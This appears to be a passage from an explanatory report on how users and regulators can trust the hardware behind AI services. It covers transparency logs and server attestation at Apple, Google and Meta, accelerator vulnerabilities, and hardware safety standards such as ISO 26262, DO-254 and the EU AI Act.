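A user's phone can check more than the user can, because it can verify a server's attestation report before it sends anything. The report contains a hash of the server's software, and the phone needs a list of acceptable hashes to compare it with. If the company sent that list to each phone privately, it could approve a spying version of the software for one afternoon or one customer, and nobody would find out.

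A *transparency log* makes this much harder. The company has to enter the hash of every release in a public list that it can add to but not shorten or edit, and phones refuse to connect to any server whose hash is missing. The company would therefore have to list a spying version before any phone would connect to it. The hash would then stay on the list permanently, and researchers could ask to see the program behind it.

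A tree of hashes makes later editing visible. The toy hash from the altered-driver example joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a log contains four releases with the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 77, and the company later tries to replace 45 with 46:

| Step | Original log | Edited log |
|---|---|---|
| first two releases | 1245 → 81 | 1246 → 82 |
| last two releases | 3077 → 70 | 3077 → 70 |
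| top of the tree | 8170 → 22 | 8270 → 25 |

Anyone who wrote down 22 before the change can see that the company has altered the log. The phone doesn't have to download the whole log. To confirm that the log contains release 30, it needs only 77, 81 and the top value. It can compute 70 from 30 and 77, then 22 from 81 and 70, and compare the result with the top value. In a log with a million releases, 20 hashes and the top value are enough.

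The company could still keep two logs and show the false one to a few phones. Users can detect this by comparing the top value of the log on their phone with the public value. If one phone in a thousand gets the false log and 5,000 phones picked at random make this comparison, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 99.3%. But if the company shows the false log only to one journalist, other users' comparisons won't detect it.

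Hiding the user's identity makes it harder to single her out. InfoQ (2025) describes how Google's private AI service sends requests through relays run by other companies, so Google doesn't see the user's IP address. But a company that also writes the phone's software might still be able to target the phone itself.

A log reveals a new software version, but someone still has to examine that version and find any flaw, possibly weeks after it has caused damage. The log also covers only software, so a change to a circuit would not appear in it.

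### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Of the three large consumer services, Apple's gives outsiders the most to examine. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a researcher with a recent Mac can check the log's consistency, download the programs behind each release and run one in a virtual machine. AppleInsider reports that Apple also released source code for the components that build and check attestation reports, including one on the user's device. Apple offers up to $1 million for finding flaws.

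A virtual machine on a Mac can't reveal a Trojan in a server in Apple's data center. The best public evidence about the servers comes from the accounting firm EY (2026), which examined how Apple prepared them between May 2025 and April 2026. Each server has to pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and the process is meant to confirm that it arrived in the same state as it left the factory. No employee can approve a server alone. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective.

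EY did not test the physical security of three outside companies that house some of the servers, and it gave no opinion on the "performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services. Apple's description of the system also excludes the accuracy of the answers. A faulty multiplier could therefore give a user the wrong arrival time without contradicting anything in the audit.

The audit period also ended before June 2026, when Apple announced that PCC would expand to Google's data centers. The servers there use Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs instead of Apple's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of every machine in the service, which should make it harder to divert a request to a machine in an attacker's laboratory.

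For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. This makes forgery harder because an attacker has to defeat more than one.

Apple promised to publish all the programs and to give researchers access to live servers in a special mode. But it introduced the service as a preview and said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. It planned an updated security guide for later in the year. Users have good reason to trust the Google part of PCC somewhat less until researchers have had time to examine it.

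### Google's and Meta's services

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. On Pixel phones, it improves suggestions and summarises recordings in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The phone sets up an encrypted, attested connection to a front-end server that runs in AMD's trusted execution environment. That server passes the request over another encrypted connection to the machines that run the model on Google's TPUs.

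SiliconANGLE (2025) overstates the protection when it writes that Google "has no way of viewing users' data" because AMD's hardware encrypts the memory. The Fabricked and TEE.fail attacks showed that AMD's protection can be defeated. The TPUs are another reason for caution, since Google designs the chips, runs the data center and writes the software.

Outside reviewers have seen part of the system. The security company NCC Group (2025) read the front-end server's source code and examined the relays, the transparency log and the rules on administrators' access. In its technical brief, Google calls its outside audit a foundational step and leaves deeper independent verification for later. eWEEK's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that researchers and privacy advocates welcome the published hashes but note that Google still controls the infrastructure.

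In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a service for offering AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta can't normally read those messages because WhatsApp encrypts them between users' phones, so the service has to decrypt them where Meta's staff can't see them. It uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware with trusted execution, and a relay hides the user's IP address. The app compares the server's report of its software with a third party's log. Meta also committed to making the logged programs and some source code available to researchers.

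A correct entry in the log doesn't prove that the app is connected to the right machine, so relay attacks remain a concern for Meta's system.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | release log, programs, some source code | hashes, technical brief, outside review | design paper, log of hashes |
| What the phone checks | server's software against the log | front-end server's attestation report | server's report against the log |
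| What outsiders can inspect | releases running on a Mac | hashes; NCC Group also saw source code | programs and some source code |
| What users take on trust | chips, physical security, the phone's own software | TPUs, physical security, the route to the model | chips, physical security, the link to the right server |

### When the model runs on the phone

Processing a request on the phone avoids the data center, but the phone's accelerator can create its own privacy risk. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) looked for *confused deputy* attacks involving accelerators for phones, cameras, industrial equipment and other devices. In these attacks, a program gets a more privileged component to do something the program isn't permitted to do.

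Suppose a user installs a malicious photo filter. The operating system stops the filter from reading her messages. But the filter may send the accelerator a request to process a picture, with the memory address of her messages in place of the picture's. The accelerator isn't bound by the operating system's restrictions and can't reliably determine which program owns that memory, so it reads the messages and returns the result to the filter. An attacker might also use it to overwrite protected memory.

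Danduri and Machiry tested accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, using a language model to help extract the technical details. The attack was feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that it affects over 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-66425.

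The figure of 100 million counts devices with affected designs, whether or not anyone has attacked them. An attacker must first get a malicious program onto the device. The sample does not show that six out of seven phones are vulnerable, because it included makers of industrial and cloud chips but not Apple or Qualcomm, whose chips are in many phones.

The proposed defence checks the accelerator's memory requests as they occur. In a simulator, it slowed programs by about 15%. Danduri and Machiry call this minimal, but a phone maker competing on speed may disagree. A vendor's acknowledgement doesn't mean the vendor has adopted this defence or repaired devices already in use.

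Other findings suggest that the problem extends beyond one study. CertiK, a security company, found two flaws in Google's EdgeTPU accelerator that may let an attacker bypass the isolation between Android and the accelerator. Google rated the flaws high and critical in its June 2026 bulletin. Users can partly protect themselves by installing updates and avoiding unfamiliar apps. They can do little about flaws like the one Kaspersky found in several Qualcomm chips, because that flaw is, according to The New Indian Express, in the BootROM, start-up code that the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip.

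### What a hardware label could add

A label might show buyers which protections a chip has, how long the manufacturer will keep fixing its firmware, and who tested it. Labels for connected devices such as cameras and door locks already work somewhat like this. Singapore's scheme has four levels. The lower two rest on the manufacturer's declaration, while the upper two require laboratory tests, so the level gives buyers an idea of the evidence behind the label.

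A recent change to AMD's consumer chips shows where a label would help. For about a decade, Ryzen processors could encrypt a computer's memory, which protects against a thief who removes the memory chips from a running machine and reads them elsewhere. AMD then dropped the feature without announcing it, and people found out only through testing in the Linux kernel, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Few buyers need this protection, but a journalist who crosses borders with a laptop might. If AMD had been required to list the feature on a label, it would have had to announce the removal or make a false statement.

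False statements are a problem with labels that companies fill in themselves. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,759 apps in Apple's app store with the apps' behavior. About four in five of the apps labeled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library. A hardware label would be harder to check, since anyone can record an app's network traffic but few people can open a chip.

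People seem to respond sensibly to clear labels. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) showed 1,371 people possible entries on a label for connected devices. Participants generally saw more risk where experts intended them to, for example when a company would sell their data. Their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, sometimes because a safer device seemed less convenient. The study measured how people react to accurate information, so it doesn't show whether they would notice that a label had little evidence behind it.

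Claims about technology that users can't see are more likely to mislead them. *"I need a better description"* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) reports a survey of 2,424 people about differential privacy, a mathematical way to protect individuals in a data set. The descriptions that companies use in practice gave people different expectations, some of which were wrong for the system described. The phrase "protected hardware" could easily have the same effect, since one user may think it means that the company can't read her data and another that the answers are correct.

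People can read too much into even a familiar symbol. Google replaced the lock icon in its Chrome browser in 2023 after finding that only 11% of participants in a study knew precisely what it meant. The icon showed that the connection was encrypted, but many people thought it meant the website was trustworthy. A lock symbol on a chip could cause the same confusion. A label that names the tester and lists what the test left out would be less memorable but more informative.

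### Relying on someone accountable

Ordinary users arguably need no transparency at all, only an accountable organisation that checks the hardware for them. Speith and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely notice even the light beside a webcam, which is far simpler than an attestation report. The experts they surveyed ranked certification highest for end users.

But the intermediary needs something to examine. NCC Group could review Google's server program because it had the source code, and independent researchers can study PCC because Apple publishes the releases. Without such access, an intermediary can only repeat what the company tells it. Users benefit from this transparency even if they never use it themselves, much as bank customers benefit from financial records that only auditors read.

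The intermediary also has to be accountable to the user, and the present arrangements for this are weak. EY prepared its report for Apple, certain security researchers and Apple's business customers. The report's opening notice states that other readers "may not rely on" it and that EY accepts no liability to them. An iPhone owner can take some comfort from the result because EY has a reputation to protect, but she couldn't hold EY responsible for anything it missed.

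Researchers who work for rewards have a different incentive, since they gain by finding a flaw. But they choose what to study, so a particular release may go unexamined. A regulator could require an audit of every important release and make the auditor liable to users, though this would cost money and could delay urgent repairs. That would probably be excessive for an assistant used only to look up recipes or flight times. It is easier to justify for one that reads someone's medical letters and private messages, because the user may never learn that somebody else has read them.

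## Hardware evidence in safety-critical systems

Regulators and standards bodies already require evidence about hardware where a wrong computation can injure or kill someone, for example by steering a car off the road. Their rules are especially detailed for road vehicles.

### Rating the danger

The main safety standard for the electronics in cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers first rate each hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters) and by controllability (how easily people could still avoid the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the mildest hazards to D for the worst.

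The standard sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

If a car's steering suddenly turns hard at motorway speed, people could die (severity 3). Cars often travel at that speed (exposure 4) and few drivers could recover (controllability 3), so the hazard is rated ASIL D. If 95% of drivers could recover (controllability 2), it would be rated ASIL C. The same chip may therefore need a great deal of evidence in a steering system and hardly any in an entertainment system.

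### How many failures the standard tolerates

Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, distinguishes systematic faults from random ones. A systematic fault is a mistake in design or manufacture, such as specifying a car with square wheels, and a careful development process can prevent it. Random faults occur because all electronics eventually fail. No process can eliminate them, so ISO 26262 limits them with three measures:

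- The *single-point fault metric* is the share of possible failures, weighted by how likely they are, that can't cause the hazard on their own. Either they are harmless or a safety mechanism catches them.
- The *latent fault metric* is the share of the remaining failures that don't stay hidden. A backup circuit that broke months ago without anyone noticing is a latent fault.
- The *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures* is the rate at which such failures violate a safety goal, for example "the car must not steer by itself". Engineers state it in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours.

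Texas Instruments lists the limits. The last column applies them to a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year:

| Level | Single-point metric | Latent metric | Dangerous failures | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 FIT | 30 |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 FIT | 30 |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 FIT | 3 |

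At the strictest level, 10 FIT is 10^-8 failures per hour, so the calculation is

10^-8 × 300 × 1,000,000 = 3.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the limit applies to specific safety goals. The fleet could therefore have three dangerous steering failures a year and another three in the brakes, though not all of them would cause a crash. For someone who drives the same car for 15 years, the chance of a dangerous steering failure would be about 1 in 22,000.

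A chip can meet the required percentages and still exceed the FIT limit. Suppose a chip has 500 FIT of safety-related failures. Under ASIL D, at most 1% of these, or 5 FIT, may cause the hazard on their own, which is within the limit of 10 FIT. A larger chip with 2,000 FIT could also reach 99%, but the remaining 1% would be 20 FIT. To meet the limit, its safety mechanisms would have to cover at least 99.5%.

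Engineers calculate such a low rate because no manufacturer can confirm it by driving. Confirming it at the usual 95% confidence level would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years of driving day and night with a thousand cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes using a fault tree, which starts from the dangerous event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or a Markov analysis, which follows a system as it moves between working and failed states. If the brakes fail only when a main circuit and its backup break in the same hour, and each breaks once in 100,000 hours, a fault tree gives a rate of one failure in 10 billion hours. This assumes that the two break independently.

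The result also depends on the failure rate of each part. Texas Instruments describes two published models for estimating these rates, which can give different rates for the same chip because of its packaging. The figure of three failures a year is therefore an engineering estimate that nobody has checked by counting actual failures. As an alternative, the standard allows engineers to assess the possible causes of a dangerous failure one by one, according to Infineon, another chip maker.

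A carmaker usually takes much of this evidence from its suppliers. *On the Application of ISO 26262* gives the example of a control unit whose supplier promises a failure rate of 3 FIT in the safety manual, which leaves 7 FIT for the other components. The carmaker can use the supplier's figure without seeing the circuit.

### Two processors a few steps apart

To reach 99%, a braking or steering controller has to detect its own processor's errors. Many controllers use lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a small circuit compares their outputs. The two cores appear as a single core to the rest of the car.

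*SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source lockstep processor in which one core runs two or three clock cycles behind the other. The delay protects against disturbances that affect both cores. Suppose a voltage dip occurs as the first core multiplies 6 by 7, and the core gets 41. The second core hasn't reached the multiplication yet, so the dip can only disturb an earlier operation in that core. When the second core multiplies, it gets 42, and comparing the two results reveals the error. If the cores had been in the same state, the dip could have made both produce 41.

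With only two cores, the comparison can't show which one was right, but a car often has time to try again. In an example from Sarraseca and colleagues, the braking software runs every 50 milliseconds and has 200 milliseconds to reach a decision, so if one run fails, the next can still trigger the brakes in time. Engineers have to show that two errors in a row are unlikely enough. A broken circuit may well fail again, so the car also needs a safe way to continue without that processor.

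Like any repeated calculation, lockstep can't detect a design flaw or hardware Trojan that both cores share. Running the cores a few cycles apart doesn't help, because the same instructions would trigger the same error in both, and the outputs would match.

### Why AI accelerators are harder to certify

ISO 26262's methods were developed for fairly small controllers and are harder to apply to AI accelerators, partly because accelerators have far more circuitry that can fail. Lei and colleagues found 13 defective GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, which is about 370 FIT (failures per billion hours), counting each defective GPU as one failure. To reduce that rate to 10 FIT, a carmaker would have to catch or neutralise about 97% of those failures. The comparison is rough because data-center GPUs work under different conditions from chips in cars, and Lei and colleagues counted only silent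 data corruption.

Showing that the safety mechanisms work also takes a lot of computing time. Engineers do this largely by injecting faults into a simulated chip and counting how many the mechanisms catch. Tung and colleagues simulated only a much reduced GPU, and even that would have taken over 340 years on a single simulator. Running every calculation twice to detect errors is practical for a small braking controller, but much harder to accept for the chip that uses the most power in the car.

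In 2018, *On the Application of ISO 26262* called many of the standard's detailed techniques very burdensome or even impossible for the hardware in automated vehicles. "Impossible" now looks too strong, since Tung and colleagues cite large fault-injection campaigns that NVIDIA has run for automotive safety. But the techniques are still burdensome, and the burden returns with every change. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) list fault injection, audits, compiler checks and recertification after software updates among the main costs. They propose a formula for these costs but have not tested it on real projects. A compiler error that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 illustrates why compilers need checking.

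Carmakers can reduce the problem by lowering the safety requirement on the accelerator. The standard lets them divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each meeting ASIL B. Andreasyan and colleagues describe vehicles in which braking and steering meet ASIL D while the software that interprets the surroundings meets ASIL B. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses a voter that accepts what two out of three channels agree on. Both arrangements depend on the parts being independent, and three channels on the same model of accelerator would be only partly independent.

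### A working chip and a missed pedestrian

A car can also be dangerous when nothing in it is broken. Its AI model may fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat even though the chip performed every multiplication correctly. ISO 26262 does little to address this risk, since ISO states that the standard's hardware part does not cover the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when working as designed.

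ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), fills part of this gap. It covers training data, model choice, testing and monitoring on the road. ISO concluded that AI was changing too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document explains how to build an assurance argument for each project. In this argument, the developer states why the system is safe enough and supports each step with evidence. This approach is more flexible than a limit of 10 FIT, but assessors could more easily disagree about whether an argument is good enough.

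ISO/PAS 8800 changes little for the chip. Its scope includes random hardware errors in AI components. However, the August 2024 draft, which ISO revised before publication, adapted the parts of ISO 26262 on systems, software and supporting processes, and did not list the hardware part. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies both standards to a model that estimates a battery's charge. It assesses the model under ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 still covers hardware faults and the ordinary software that prepares the model's input.

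One annex does connect the model to its hardware. It covers how to show that an AI system is safe in its "target execution environment", the computer in the car, and how to analyse the differences between this computer and the one used in development. These differences can matter. For example, compressing the weights for the accelerator made Warnecke and colleagues' traffic-sign model less accurate.

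The rules are still changing. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. On 14 October 2026, it opened a 12-week ballot on a new draft of the hardware part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*. The separate guidelines for semiconductors were still a working draft in March.

### Aircraft

A failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a tenth of the ASIL D rate for cars. That limit covers every technical cause, including hardware.

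*AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, recognises DO-254, an industry guideline from 2000 for aircraft electronics. The American FAA has a matching circular. An applicant may use another method if EASA agrees that it is equally safe. DO-254 focuses on how engineers specify, design and verify a chip, and its requirements increase with the severity of a possible failure.

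*Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol et al., 2024) examines how the European guidance would apply to GPUs. The guidance treats a device as simple only if someone could realistically verify it comprehensively, so a GPU counts as complex. An applicant can produce evidence from the design itself if the chip was developed for the aircraft, but with a commercial chip has to identify the functions being used, switch off the others safely, stay within the manufacturer's limits and consider how the chip could fail. The applicant also has to account for any microcode, the low-level instructions stored in the chip, that those functions depend on.

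These demands are reasonable, but a buyer of GPUs may be unable to meet them from the published documents. For example, Lesage and colleagues could not tell whether NVIDIA had based the processor cores in its Jetson AGX Xavier, a chip for embedded systems, on an existing Arm design, or how much it had changed that design. They recommend stress tests in addition to reading the documentation.

Timing is a further difficulty. The Xavier's 512-core GPU shares a memory controller with the main processor, so a program on one can delay a program on the other. A flight computer fails if it produces the right answer too late. European guidance on multi-core processors, AMC 20-193, requires applicants to find such interference and show that the software works correctly despite it. Lesage and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, offer an early method for modelling these delays,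 but they did not certify a GPU with it.

### Medical devices

Medical rules give manufacturers more freedom. Under ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and justifies what remains. IEC 60601-1, the standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to stay safe when any single part fails. Neither sets a general limit in FIT (failures per billion hours). The lack of a common limit makes sense for products as different as thermometers and ventilators, but it leaves hospitals less able to compare two devices.

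The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers software sold without a machine. The manufacturer must state the minimum hardware, network and security measures needed to run the software as intended. For a diagnostic model, that could mean a particular type of GPU with error correction turned on. A hospital that follows these instructions has the right type of GPU, but it would still have to test the GPU or check the model's answers to find out whether the GPU has developed a fault.

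### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article gives redundancy, such as backups, as one way to achieve this. It also mentions attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components or misleading inputs, and attempts to extract confidential information.

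The article does not mention chips, but it seems to cover them, since a flipped bit in memory is a fault within the system on any natural reading. The introduction to the Act adds that security measures should take account of the underlying computing infrastructure where appropriate. Providers must describe the intended hardware in the technical documentation, but they could name the right GPU without any evidence that it works. Unlike ISO 26262, the Act sets no failure rate.

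Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. The European Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

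### The evidence these rules accept

Safety standards support the claim that trust in AI requires information about hardware, but they seldom support the stronger claim that someone must inspect the chip. They mostly call for indirect evidence, such as failure rates, test results, records of the development process and an assessor's report. They also include some checking of results. Lockstep, for example, compares the outputs of two cores but doesn't identify what went wrong inside either one.

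Safety standards seldom require a manufacturer to disclose its whole design to the buyer. Andreasyan and colleagues complain that Arm limits independent checks by restricting access to its technology through confidentiality agreements, but they note that carmakers have long relied on Arm-based lockstep controllers for safety-critical work. They favour RISC-V, an instruction set whose specification anyone can read, and cite a RISC-V lockstep core from Andes Technology that received ASIL D certification in 2025. But an instruction set defines only what a processor must do, so a company can build a RISC-V core and keep the circuit secret.

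Certifying a custom aircraft chip comes closer to inspecting it, because the applicant has the design and must verify it. Common Criteria, a security standard used for the chips in bank cards and passports, goes further. At its higher levels, independent evaluators examine the design, though the public cannot see it.

These standards also allow some faults. INL, a nanotechnology institute in Lyon, describes a French research project that treats hardware reliability as mandatory for trustworthy AI in safety-critical uses. The project defines "explaining" AI hardware as ensuring that it is free of errors. ISO 26262 does not require this, since even ASIL D allows up to 10 FIT of dangerous failures for each safety goal. The standards' approach is more realistic, because an engineer can show that a failure rate is low but not that a chip will never fail.

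### When the supplier is the attacker

Failure rates don't help against sabotage, because nobody can give one for a Trojan that waits for a trigger. In *Trustworthy Integrated Circuits*, Rama, Ayache and colleagues explain that functional safety covers systematic and random faults, while security covers intentional ones. They warn against treating safety and security separately, since an attack on a car's chip can cause the same accident as a worn circuit. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity but leaves the details to a separate standard.

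That standard, ISO/SAE 21434, was published in 2021. It requires manufacturers to identify possible attacks on a vehicle and rate each by the harm it could cause and how feasible it is. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker would need. A Trojan like the one in the traffic-sign experiment would rate low on feasibility because it requires access to the chip's design or the factory. A carmaker could reasonably accept that risk, but it would then have no protection against a government that made the effort to get that access.

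The standard also requires carmakers to assess their suppliers' security work and agree with them on who does what. This should help with careless suppliers, but a malicious one can sign the agreement and supply convincing documents. UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity management compulsory for new cars in the EU and elsewhere, lists hardware "engineered to enable an attack" among the threats to consider, but its main countermeasure is good development practice, which a dishonest supplier would not intend to follow.

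Military buyers address this problem more directly by restricting who may make or handle a chip. The US Department of Defense has long required custom chips for certain military systems to come from accredited suppliers. Its procurement rules also require contractors to buy electronic parts from the original manufacturer or an authorised dealer where possible, which makes counterfeits less likely. From December 2027, a US law will largely bar federal agencies from buying products containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers.

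Like domestic manufacturing, these restrictions limit who could tamper with a chip but don't show that no one did. The accreditation rule also covers only custom chips, while the accelerators that run large AI models are mostly commercial products made in Taiwan. A military that wants to run these models has to either accept chips made outside its accredited factories or settle for much slower ones.
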